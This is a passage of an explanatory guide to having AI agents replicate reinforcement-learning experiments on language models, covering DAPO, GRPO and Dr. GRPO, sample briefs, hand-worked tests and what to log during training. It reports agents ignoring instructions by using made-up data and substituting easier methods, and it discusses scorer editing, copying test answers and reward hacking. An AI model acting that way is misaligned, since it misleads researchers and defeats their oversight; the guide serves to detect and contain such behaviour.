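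Model size is a poor guide to how much compute a run needs. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports that a DAPO-style run on another 32-billion-parameter model, for a visual task, took 4.2 hours on 32 newer GPUs, or 134 GPU-hours. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), runs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 240 to 288 GPU-hours each. The compute budget also has to cover failed runs. The whole *Spatial-IQ* project used about 5,000 GPU-hours, including preliminary and failed runs. One configuration drew a single question per batch and stopped before its first update because dynamic sampling broke down.

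### A smaller experiment that tests one component

Clip-Higher is a good candidate for a small test because it changes one setting. With GRPO's usual clipping limit of 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round doesn't improve the training objective any further. A token with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. Yu and colleagues argue that this holds back unlikely tokens, so the policy's answers become alike and its entropy collapses early. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

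In the paper's table, changing the upper limit adds two points, which is less than one AIME problem. Detecting such a small gain would take many compute-heavy runs. The effect on entropy should be much easier to see and should appear early in training. A researcher can therefore train a small model twice, changing only the upper limit, and compare the entropy.

*PriFT* (2026) reports DAPO runs on models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each run lasted 100 rounds and took about seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. Running three seeds for each of the two limits would therefore take 168 GPU-hours and cost about $340 at the same price per GPU-hour. The experiment would test the explanation for Clip-Higher on a small model. It would not show that accuracy improves, and a negative result would not refute the DAPO paper's finding for 32 billion parameters.

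A small change to the experiment can keep it from testing Clip-Higher at all. Yu and colleagues update the policy 16 times on each round of answers. If an agent simplifies this to one update per round, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the new and old probabilities are still equal when the program computes the update. Their ratio is 1, so clipping never takes effect, and runs with and without Clip-Higher differ only by chance. The researcher might mistakenly take this as evidence that Clip-Higher doesn't work.

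Changing the test can have a similar effect. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is popular for small experiments, but verl's *Algorithm Baselines* (2025) lists scores from 92% to 97% for three methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. That leaves little room for DAPO to show an advantage. Scoring DAPO's released weights would confirm the 50%, but not that the training method produces it. verl also publishes a smaller DAPO result, 36.3% on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model, along with the command and log. Repeating that run would be a useful check of the installation, but it can't show that DAPO is better than GRPO without a GRPO run for comparison.

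### Surveying what the authors released

Before the researcher chooses the claim, the target result and the limits of the job, the agent should survey the code, weights, data and reported problems. For DAPO, ByteDance Seed lists all the main materials, including the training script and the program that checks answers. The survey should also cover details that could change the result. verl keeps one version of the DAPO code frozen for reproduction and another that continues to change. Its guide states that the paper's best run did not use overlong filtering, although the ablation table includes it. In May 2025, verl also set the default weight to zero for a term that directly encourages entropy. An agent that installed an older version could leave this term on in the runs with and without Clip-Higher and hide the entropy collapse that Clip-Higher is supposed to prevent.

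Agents are fairly good at this kind of survey. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that people had reported on GitHub while trying to use the code of 1,149 machine learning papers. They gave agents each paper and its code, hid the reports, and asked for a ranked list of likely obstacles. The agents had no internet access and could not run anything. A language model then compared the first ten items on each list with the hidden reports.

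The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, found something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers and identified the exact problem for 59.7%. Across all individual reports, it found 58.1% approximately and 25.4% exactly. It usually looked in the right area, but someone still had to find the cause. Each survey cost $1.26 on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a related problem almost as often (89.0%) for $0.29.

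These rates are approximate because the judge was also GPT-5.5, and a person who checked 100 of its matches rejected 16. All the papers had at least one reported problem, so the study can't show how well agents recognize code that works. False alarms seem to be uncommon, though. When Li and colleagues examined 89 top-ranked findings that matched no report, they found concrete evidence in the code for every one.

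More than half of the reported problems were silent errors in the setup, such as a settings file that doesn't match the paper, and the agent found these most reliably. It was worse at predicting late crashes and final numbers that differ from the paper's, since those often appear only when someone runs the code. A survey can therefore show that a job isn't ready to start, but finding no problems doesn't mean the code will reproduce the result. Outside a benchmark, the agent should also read the existing reports, since there is no reason to hide them.

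### Dividing the work

Charles Low's undated notes, *On ML Experiments*, compare three ways of replicating papers with a language model. In the most cautious, the researcher writes the code and asks the model for help with individual functions. Low found that this approach gave him the cleanest code and the best understanding but was the slowest.

He also tried giving Claude Code the paper and almost complete autonomy on a rented machine, but could not get this to work. The agent kept using made-up data in full runs, although he had told it to use such data only for development. For a film search experiment, he told it to have a language model write queries from the films' descriptions. Instead, it used a template, "What movie is" followed by the title. The agent did not investigate when accuracy rose above 99%. When its results were far from the paper's, knowing the correct numbers did not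 help it find the fault. Low couldn't easily find it either, because he had not followed the code.

His compromise is to write a detailed specification, let the agent implement one phase, and review the code before the next. He had only begun to test this when he wrote the notes, and he expected that choosing the right stopping points and making the agent respect them would be hard. One person's experience can't establish which arrangement is best, and current agents may do better alone. But several of his problems also appeared in *RECLAIM*, where agents substituted easier methods or built on baselines that were visibly wrong. These problems suggest stopping for review after the survey, after a smoke test (a very short run that checks the pipeline), and after the first baseline result. Each stop gives the researcher something specific to inspect before the next step, which takes more resources.

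### What the agent may touch

For a training job, the agent needs permission to read the paper and code, write to its own working directory, download named models and packages, start and cancel jobs in one queue, and read their logs. The researcher should enforce other limits through the machine or cloud account, because the agent may not follow instructions, as Falck and colleagues' experiment with prompts suggested.

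The spending cap belongs in the cloud account or job scheduler, where the agent can't raise it. An agent that kept restarting a broken 128-GPU job for eight hours overnight would spend about $2,000. Because an agent can use any key that its commands can read, its credentials should work only for this project and should not allow it to delete shared storage or publish files.

The agent should be able to read the evaluation code but not change it, because even a well-meant repair can alter the score. According to verl, some of its GSM8K results count only answers in one format, and accepting more formats might raise them. If an agent made that change halfway through, the score could go up without the policy improving.

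The agent should not have access to the test answers, because it could train on them or copy them into its results. The training job can save the policy, and a separate job under another account can score it and return only the result. Public tests are harder to protect. The AIME 2024 answers, for example, are online, so the agent should have internet access only to the sites it needs. If the researcher instead sets aside some training questions for testing, they have to remove duplicates first, or the same question may end up in both sets.

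### A sample brief

This brief is for the Clip-Higher experiment. Its budget leaves room for a smoke test and two failed runs. Its thresholds are judgement calls. It includes an accuracy check because entropy can also rise when a policy starts producing gibberish.

> Test whether raising the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 prevents entropy collapse in a small model. Train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the frozen DAPO code and the supplied training questions, running both limits with seeds 1, 2 and 3. Use 100 rounds per run, 128 questions and 16 updates per round, 32 answers per question, at most 3,000 tokens per answer and no entropy bonus. Change nothing else. The target is met if mean entropy over the last 20 rounds is at least 50% higher with 0.28, and higher for every seed. As a separate check, use the scoring job to confirm that mean accuracy on the 1,000 held-out questions after round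 100 is no more than two points lower with 0.28. Use at most 250 GPU-hours, and do not edit the scorer or search for held-out answers. Stop for approval after the survey, after the smoke test and after the first 0.20 run. If a completed experiment misses the target, report it as a valid negative result without further tuning. List crashed, unfinished or altered runs separately.

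## Having the agent implement a method the researcher does not fully understand

A researcher can delegate a method without being able to derive it, but still has to check whether the agent implemented the right one. A program that runs without errors is weak evidence, since 63 of the 400 attempts in *RECLAIM* rewrote a method without checking any part of it against the paper. It helps if the agent first restates the method in plain words and lists every decision the paper leaves open, so that the researcher can settle the ones that affect the claim. The agent then writes the code and shows which line implements each equation. Tests on small inputs come before any long run.

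Suppose the researcher wants to test a claim about GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that two divisions in GRPO's formula distort training. One divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The other divides each answer's loss (the quantity that training reduces) by the answer's length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. A researcher can understand this claim without following its derivation.

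### Listing the decisions the paper leaves open

The restatement should describe what goes into the method, what comes out and each step in between, with a quotation from the paper beside every step. The researcher should compare its formulas with the PDF, because converting a PDF to text can drop a term. The list of open decisions comes from the same reading. For a comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, it might start like this:

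| Open decision | Options | Effect on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which standard deviation GRPO divides by | Population (dividing by G) or sample (dividing by G − 1) | Small: rescales every advantage by the same factor |
| How to average the loss over tokens | By each answer's length, by the group's total length, or by a constant | Large: this is half of the claim |
| Which constant Dr. GRPO uses | The longest permitted answer, or another number | Changes the size of each update |
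| Penalty for drifting from the reference model | On or off | Has to be the same in both runs; Liu and colleagues leave it off |
| Text placed around each question | One of several templates, or none | Large: changes the score before training starts |
| Divisor when all answers in a group score the same | Add a tiny constant, or set the advantages to zero | None: the advantages are zero either way |

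The researcher doesn't need to know the right choice for every row. It helps to ask which reported number could change if the agent chose the other option. Where nothing important would change, the agent can decide, as long as it records its choice.

The authors' code often resolves the remaining rows, but it may contradict the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real disagreements between papers and their code from GitHub reports and published reproduction attempts, and adds 543 artificial ones that GPT-5 planted in other code releases. In one example, the paper scales and shifts a layer's output by two learned numbers, but the code first maps both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so rebuilding the layer from the text would produce a different model.

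Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. The models had the most trouble with components that are in the code but that the paper never mentions, which someone working from the paper has no way to guess.

The disagreements between paper and code that the models reported were mostly real. For 20 papers, the researchers checked the reported disagreements that were not in their dataset, and confirmed 94.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.7% of those from GPT-5. One of Gemini's three mistakes occurred because a term was lost from a formula when the PDF was converted to text. An agent's list of disagreements is therefore worth reading, but a short list does not mean that the paper and code agree. The models answered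 from a single prompt, so an agent that can search the files and run the code may find more.

When the paper and its code disagree, the agent should follow the code if the researcher wants to recover the reported number, since that number probably came from the code. If the researcher wants to know whether the published idea works, the agent should follow the paper. The final report has to state which one the agent followed.

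### Settling a decision by hand

A researcher can settle the first row of the list with a calculator, without asking a statistician. If a question has four answers and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong answer's reward is 0.25 below it. The squares of these four distances add up to 0.75. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.433. Dividing by 3 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.5.

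| Version | Divisor | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, population standard deviation | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, sample standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, no division | none | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The first two versions differ by the same factor, 1.15, for every group of four with mixed rewards, so choosing between them is like changing the learning rate slightly. If the training also penalizes drift from a reference model, the balance between reward and penalty shifts by the same 15%. The agent can pick either version if it uses the same one throughout.

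Dropping the division has a different effect, because the divisor varies from question to question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the consequence for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of G answers are correct, the population standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

For k = 1 and G = 4 this gives 0.433, which matches the hand calculation. They prove that if the difference between a question's right and wrong answers is held constant, the size of the update from that question is proportional to σ in GRPO and to σ² in Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.5 when four are. The question with one correct answer therefore gets 66% as much weight as the evenly split question in GRPO, but only 44% as much in Dr. GRPO.

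A question whose answers are split one to seven still moves the policy less than an evenly split one, because only one of its answers has a large advantage and the other seven have small ones. This makes a common description of the bias slightly misleading. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the formula gives the most weight to questions that are almost decided, which is true of the advantages of single answers but not of the question as a whole.

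The extra weight isn't obviously harmful either. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation reduced each question to a single probability of success, so a real language model may behave differently.

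GRPO also divides by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, each have an advantage of −0.5. Each token gets −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one. This pushes the policy less strongly away from long wrong answers, so they can become more common. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, so a token's penalty does not depend on the answer's length.

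### How much the choice changes training

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. Wrong answers on the test questions were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. The result matters because many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

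*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), from a second group, also reports that wrong answers were longer than correct ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO's way of averaging. Question difficulty may explain some of the gap, because hard questions need longer answers and produce more wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own data.

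The choice of GRPO version may hardly affect accuracy in a short run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares versions on GSM8K, using a model with about a billion parameters. After 80 training steps, standard GRPO solved 52.6% of the test questions. Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% with one seed and 54.4% with the other, so its lead was about as large as the difference between seeds.

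Which decisions a researcher can leave to the agent depends on the claim being tested. The agent could choose the rule for averaging the loss if the researcher is measuring GSM8K accuracy after 80 steps, but not if the researcher is testing whether GRPO makes wrong answers longer, because the wrong rule would remove that effect.

### Linking each equation to a line of code

After the researcher has settled the list, the agent writes the code and a map from the paper's equations to the lines of code that implement them. The example map below is for code that uses PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The table `rewards` has one row per question and one column per answer, and `mask` is 1 for each answer token and 0 for padding.

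| Part of the method | Line of code |
| --- | --- |
| Average reward of the group | `mean = rewards.mean(dim=1, keepdim=True)` |
| Population standard deviation | `std = rewards.std(dim=1, correction=0, keepdim=True)` |
| GRPO advantage | `adv = (rewards - mean) / (std + 1e-6)` |
| Dr. GRPO advantage | `adv = rewards - mean` |
| GRPO: average over the answer's own length | `(loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)` |
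| Dr. GRPO: divide by the longest permitted answer | `(loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / 3000` |

A researcher who doesn't program can still ask what each line averages over. In the first line, `dim=1` averages over the answers to one question. Using `dim=0` would average over different questions, and the program would still finish without an error.

The map also reveals library defaults. Without `correction=0`, PyTorch computes the sample standard deviation, while MindSpore's equivalent function computes the population standard deviation, according to MindSpore's *Differences with torch.std*. Two programs that both call `std` can therefore return 1.5 and 1.73 for the same correct answer.

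If a training library already contains the method, the map lists settings instead of lines of code. To turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO, verl lists three changes: dividing the token losses by a constant, turning off division by the standard deviation, and turning off the penalty for drift. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that turns off division by the standard deviation and an option to calculate it over the whole batch. It also lists settings that reproduce several published papers, which are a good starting point for an agent.

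A method's name is not enough to identify its settings. In EasyDeL, another training library, the GRPO configuration defaults to DAPO's loss, which divides by the total number of tokens in a group. An agent that selected GRPO there and kept the defaults would test a different averaging rule from the one Liu and colleagues criticize.

### Keeping track of a whole paper

A full paper can contain dozens of such requirements, and an agent may lose some of them over a long job. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each one separately. For example, one record covers a method that penalizes a model for changing parameters that mattered for an earlier task. The record contains the formula quoted from the paper, three things the code must do (including using a default penalty strength of 10,000) and a status.

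The system assigns every record to a file before it writes any code. Each finished file comes with a note listing the requirements it covers and the choices the agent inferred because nothing specified them. A review then marks each requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper, and the agent repairs the failures. The agent also receives relevant code from projects the paper cites, but not from the paper's own release.

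Hu and colleagues tested the system on *PaperBench Code-Dev*, where nobody runs the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7, about the same as the rival system DeepCode, which scored 73.5 with the same model. Their tests with parts of the system removed are more informative. With Gemini 3 Flash, the complete system scored 39.7, compared with 25.6 without the requirement records and 21.6 without the code from related projects. It outscored both reduced versions on all 20 papers.

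On one of those papers, removing the records lowered the score from 53.8 to 21.3. The agent still produced code that looked like a working project, but it left out baselines and comparisons named in the paper. These results support keeping a written list, although each figure comes from one attempt per paper, and the judge did not check whether the code reproduces any result. The choice of model also mattered, since the same system scored 34 points lower with Gemini than with Claude.

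### Writing one function at a time

Errors accumulate as the agent writes more of the code. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They took four papers whose code they had confirmed to work and removed some of 85 important functions, averaging 26 lines each. The agent received the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passed if every result was within 5% of the original code's result.

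With one function missing, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most agents passed almost none. This is roughly what would happen if an agent had an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right, which would give a pass rate of 13% for two functions and below 1% for five.

The models are old, and current ones would certainly do better on single functions, but their success rates still multiply across functions. An agent that gets 95% of its functions right has about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. Testing each function as the agent writes it keeps one mistake from going unnoticed among nine correct functions.

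The benchmark also shows why getting a program to run is not enough. The agent's first version crashed in 69.4% of runs. Debugging got the code working in 29.1% of runs, but only 18.6% of runs ended with correct results, so about a third of the repaired programs apparently ran but gave wrong numbers.

GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%) when one function was missing. Kim and colleagues found that the agents could often infer the function from the surrounding code and tended to imitate that code's style. When four functions were missing, agents without the paper failed completely. For a new method, there may be no surrounding code to imitate, or the agent may imitate code for an older method.

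### Four tests before the first long run

The first test is whether the agent's function returns the values the researcher calculated by hand, 1.73 and −0.58. The test needs a second question, because a function that mistakenly pools all the answers in a batch would still pass if the batch held answers to only one question. If the second question has rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, its correct advantages are 0.58 and −1.73, while the faulty function returns 1 or −1 for every answer to both questions. A third question on which all answers are correct should give only zeros.

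The clipping rule also needs a test case worked out by hand, which a researcher can check without knowing why clipping helps. If a token has become 1.5 times as probable and its advantage is 1, the clipped objective should be 1.2 with an upper clipping limit of 0.2, and 1.28 with DAPO's limit of 0.28.

The second test uses a limiting case, in which the new method must give the same result as an older one. The older method, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. For rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 by G/(G − 1), here 4/3, gives the same numbers. Liu and colleagues and Bay and Yearick both prove that this holds for any rewards. The agent can therefore try thousands of random groups, and any mismatch reveals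 an error.

Clipping provides another limiting case. With only one update per batch, the clipped objective reduces to the unclipped one, as Hugging Face notes. That would make a Clip-Higher experiment useless, but it allows a good test, because two runs with upper limits of 0.2 and 0.28 should then produce identical updates from the same batch. The test can't reveal a mistake in the clipping code itself, so the case worked by hand is still necessary.

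For the third test, the agent has to match an intermediate number in the paper. Liu and colleagues report how well models score before any training, with different templates around the question. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model in the Clip-Higher brief, on 500 problems from MATH:

| Text around the question | Score before training |
| --- | --- |
| R1 template (asks for reasoning and answer in marked sections) | 21.2% |
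| Qwen-Math template (asks for step-by-step reasoning) | 33.0% |
| No template | 61.8% |

The agent can quickly repeat one of these measurements, using the paper's limit of 3,000 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token. The result should be within a point or two of the published one. If the agent gets about 62% where it should get 33%, it has probably left out the template. A score that matches none of the three may mean that the grading program marks correct answers as wrong, which would also corrupt the reward during training.

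Checking this number also keeps the researcher from misreading the final result. After training with the Qwen-Math template, the model scored 74.2%, which is 41 points above its starting score with the template but only 12 points above the untrained model's score without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from repairing damage that the template did.

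The last test compares two independent implementations. The researcher gives a second agent, preferably one that uses a different model, the paper and the settled decisions, but not the first agent's code. Both programs then process the same saved rewards, token probabilities and answer lengths. Their advantages, losses and updates should agree apart from rounding. The comparison takes minutes because it requires no training. When the results differ, the cause is often a decision missing from the list, such as which standard deviation to use.

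Agreement between the two programs is less informative, because both may contain the same mistake. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based. All five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula contains no such division. Comparing any two of them would not have revealed the mistake. Two agents that learned from the same public code could easily repeat it, so at least one test needs answers of unequal length and an expected value calculated from the formula.

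### What working reference code adds

Existing code that does the same calculation can supply a correct answer for almost any input. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that depended on this. Mishra-Sharma wanted a program that predicts the properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and can compute gradients automatically. He knew the subject only in general terms and could not have written the program himself in a reasonable time. Experts had spent months to years on similar programs with fewer features.

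Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the project for a few days with occasional supervision. It had access to CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, and was instructed to write tests against it and run them continually. The target was agreement within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS agrees with the other standard program. When a result was wrong, the agent could compare its intermediate quantities with those from CLASS to narrow down where the two diverged. It also kept a file of failed approaches so that later sessions would not repeat them.

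The new program came within 1% of CLASS across its main outputs. It did not reach acceptable accuracy in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider it ready for production use. For a while the agent tested only one set of physical parameters, so it missed errors that appeared with others. It also spent hours on bugs that he thinks a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. This is a company's account of its own product and covers only one project, but it includes enough of the failures to be useful.

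Reinforcement learning code benefits less from a reference, because training involves chance. Two correct programs can produce different policies from the same settings, so comparing their final scores to within 0.1% would be pointless. The researcher can compare exactly only the parts that involve no randomness, such as the advantages and the loss for a saved batch. The comparison should cover many different batches, to avoid the gap Mishra-Sharma found in his agent's tests.

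### Why the agent's own tests prove little

An agent that misunderstands a method will usually put the same misunderstanding into its tests. For example, it might misread Dr. GRPO as removing only the division by length. It would then write code that still divides by the standard deviation, and a test that expects an advantage of 1.73 for the correct answer. That test would pass, as would any others based on the same misreading. If the researcher works out the correct value, 0.75, from the paper and tests for that instead, the code will fail immediately.

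Asking the model to check its own code helps only somewhat. In AutoExperiment, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with one attempt, and at least one of five attempts was correct on 48.2%. When the model chose among its own attempts, its score rose by only part of that difference. Tests that the agent writes can still catch crashes and show when a later change breaks something that used to work. They can't show that the code implements the paper's method unless the expected values come from a source other than the agent.

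The researcher therefore has to understand enough to supply or check those values. For GRPO, this means knowing that a reward is the score for one answer, that an advantage measures that score relative to the scores of other answers to the same question, and that the advantages in a group add up to zero. The researcher also has to know what differs between the two runs being compared, what must stay the same, and what result would count against the claim. The researcher doesn't need to derive the update rule or know how the library distributes work over GPUs.

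The researcher can gain some of this understanding during the work. Mishra-Sharma learned a surprising amount of physics by following the agent's recorded changes and looking up what he didn't recognize. For a training job, the researcher should do this before the long run. If the researcher can't explain why the correct answer in the small example gets 0.75, the agent should explain it again with different rewards, and the researcher should predict the new numbers before seeing them.

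## Launching and watching a reinforcement learning run

Once the code passes its tests on small inputs, the agent can start training. Training should go through four stages, from a smoke test to the full run, and the researcher should set the condition for passing each stage before that stage begins. Otherwise the agent decides whether a run that has already taken hours is good enough to continue.

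NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, a walkthrough from July 2026, is a detailed public example. Codex with GPT-5.5 set up training software on a rented machine with one GPU, trained a small model to count stars in images, and then implemented a new reinforcement learning algorithm from a paper. NVIDIA makes the GPU and develops the training software, so this is a vendor's account of its own products. It is still useful because it reports a method that failed and several mistakes the agent made.

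### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent runs | Condition for passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke test | A few updates on a few questions, then saving, reloading and scoring the policy | Every step finishes, the parameters change, the reloaded policy gives the same score, and the projected time fits the budget |
| Baseline evaluation | The final scoring program on the untrained model | The score agrees with any published one, and enough questions get both right and wrong answers |
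| Short run | 5% to 10% of the planned updates, at full batch size and answer length | Reward rises, held-out accuracy does not fall, and training resumes correctly after a deliberate interruption |
| Full run | The planned settings, without changes | The run reaches the planned number of updates, and the log explains every restart |

In NVIDIA's smoke test, the agent had to start a reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. It downloaded missing components, moved large files to the right disk and fixed configuration errors until one training step finished. This took between 40 minutes and an hour.

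Finishing one training step is a weak check, because it does not show how long the full run will take or whether the saved model works. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents train language models, describes a session with both problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, at writing short Python functions. It started training on 203,178 examples, and the job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The full run would have taken almost 15 hours, which the agent could have calculated from the first few minutes.

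The agent then trained the model on 20,000 examples. That run finished, but the saved model would not load for scoring because a configuration file was missing. After the agent fixed this, the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent ran training once more, on 30,000 examples, and the model reached 37.3%. Before training, it had scored 0% on a sample of 20 problems. A smoke test that timed a few updates and then scored a saved model would have exposed both faults within the first hour.

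GRPO learns only from groups of answers with mixed rewards, and the baseline evaluation shows whether there are enough of them. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, a group of eight answers is all wrong or all right 92% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, this happens 43% of the time, and at 50%, less than 1%. The agent can sample eight answers to each of 100 training questions and count the groups with mixed rewards. If fewer than about 20 are mixed, the researcher should probably choose easier questions or start with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

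The short run needs enough data to show an effect. NVIDIA warns that Codex sometimes got stuck repeating runs with too few steps or too small a batch, and a person had to redirect it. If a short run shows no improvement, the agent can train repeatedly on the same 32 questions with mixed rewards. If the policy doesn't improve even on those, the update or the scoring program is probably faulty.

During the longer stages, the training job should not depend on the agent's session. Rank and colleagues had to tell Claude Code to wait for every process to finish before sending its last message, because it might otherwise assume that background jobs would continue after the session ended. Submitting the job to a scheduler avoids this problem.

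### NVIDIA's counting task

After the smoke test, Codex wrote a program that draws colored stars on canvases of different sizes and asks how many there are of each color. It then had five hours to train the model on this task. These are the results on a fixed set of 64 held-out images:

| Training | Images with every count correct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16 (25.0%) |
| First small run | 50 (78.1%) |
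| 2,048 examples, 160 steps | 61 (95.3%) |
| 4,096 examples, 320 steps | 62 (96.9%) |

The best result took less than an hour. Codex reported that the remaining errors were counts off by one, and suggested more training images with crowded scenes.

The gain from 16 to 62 images is far too large to be chance, but doubling the data and steps at the end added only one image. The training and test images came from the same program, so the result does not show that the model can count objects in photographs.

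None of this improvement came from reinforcement learning. In an earlier session, GRPO had not improved accuracy on the task, and Codex proposed supervised training instead. This was sensible because the program that draws the stars can also generate unlimited examples with correct counts. NVIDIA does not explain why GRPO failed or publish its training curves. GRPO may not suit the task, but a bad setting or a fault in the reward could also have caused the failure.

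### What to log

| Quantity | What it measures | Bad reading | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Average score of the rollouts | Flat from the start | Questions too hard or too easy, or a faulty scorer |
| Held-out accuracy | Correct answers to questions outside the training set | Falls while reward rises | Memorization or reward hacking |
| Divergence from the starting model | How far the token probabilities have moved | Exactly zero after several updates, or a sudden jump | Updates not reaching the policy, or steps that are too large |
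| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its choices | Falls towards zero early, or climbs steeply | Answers becoming alike, or turning into gibberish |
| Answer length | Average number of tokens, and the share of answers cut off | Many answers reach the limit | Correct work cut off before the final answer |
| Probability gap | Disagreement between the generation and training software about the same tokens | Large even when both hold the same weights | Wrong weights loaded, or different numerical settings |

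A reward that gives partial credit can be much higher than the accuracy. In the counting task, the untrained model's average reward was 0.705, although it got only a quarter of the images completely right. The model could raise this average by getting closer on images it still gets wrong. The agent should therefore log exact accuracy separately, using the same scoring program and settings as the baseline evaluation.

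To measure divergence, the agent takes the tokens in the policy's own answers and averages

ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

A divergence of 0.05 means that the policy makes these tokens about 5% more probable than the starting model does. Divergence normally grows during training, and how high is too high depends on the method, partly because some methods penalize divergence and others don't. It is best to compare the value with that of an earlier run of the same method at the same number of updates. A jump within a few updates is worth investigating even if the value is still low.

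Entropy is highest when all next tokens are equally likely and zero when the policy always makes the same choice. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. When entropy collapses, groups with mixed rewards become rare, so the agent should also log the share of groups with mixed rewards.

Tracking answer length requires two numbers, the average length and the share of answers that reach the limit, because the average alone doesn't show how many answers were cut off. If 30% of answers reach the limit, the scorer will usually mark them wrong even when the reasoning was sound. The policy may then learn to give shorter answers, which raises its reward without improving its mathematics. Running the baseline evaluation with a higher limit would show before training whether the limit is lowering the score.

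The probability gap exists because most training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with the same weights, because they do the arithmetic differently (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*). The paper cites earlier work in which sudden increases in this gap contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

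Tiny differences in token probabilities can add up over a long answer. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% lower than the generation program, their probabilities for a 5,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 150. In practice, differences in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent should measure the gap immediately after copying new weights to the generation program, when it should be close to zero, and again just before the next copy, when some gap is normal because the policy has changed since the last one.

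### How reward hacking appears in the curves

Reward hacking means the policy raises its reward without doing the intended task better. In the logs, reward typically keeps rising while held-out accuracy stops improving or falls. The same pattern appears when a policy memorizes its training questions. To tell the two apart, the agent can score the held-out answers twice, once with the scorer that supplies the reward and once with an independent check.

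| Reward on training questions | Same scorer on held-out questions | Independent check on held-out questions | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy is learning the task |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | It is memorizing the training questions |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | It is exploiting the scorer |

If the scorer accepted any answer that contains the correct number, a policy could earn full reward on many questions by listing every number from 1 to 100. As training made this more common, the reward would rise quickly and the answers would get longer. Entropy would fall because the lists are all alike, and divergence from the starting model would jump. Accuracy measured on only the final answer would fall.

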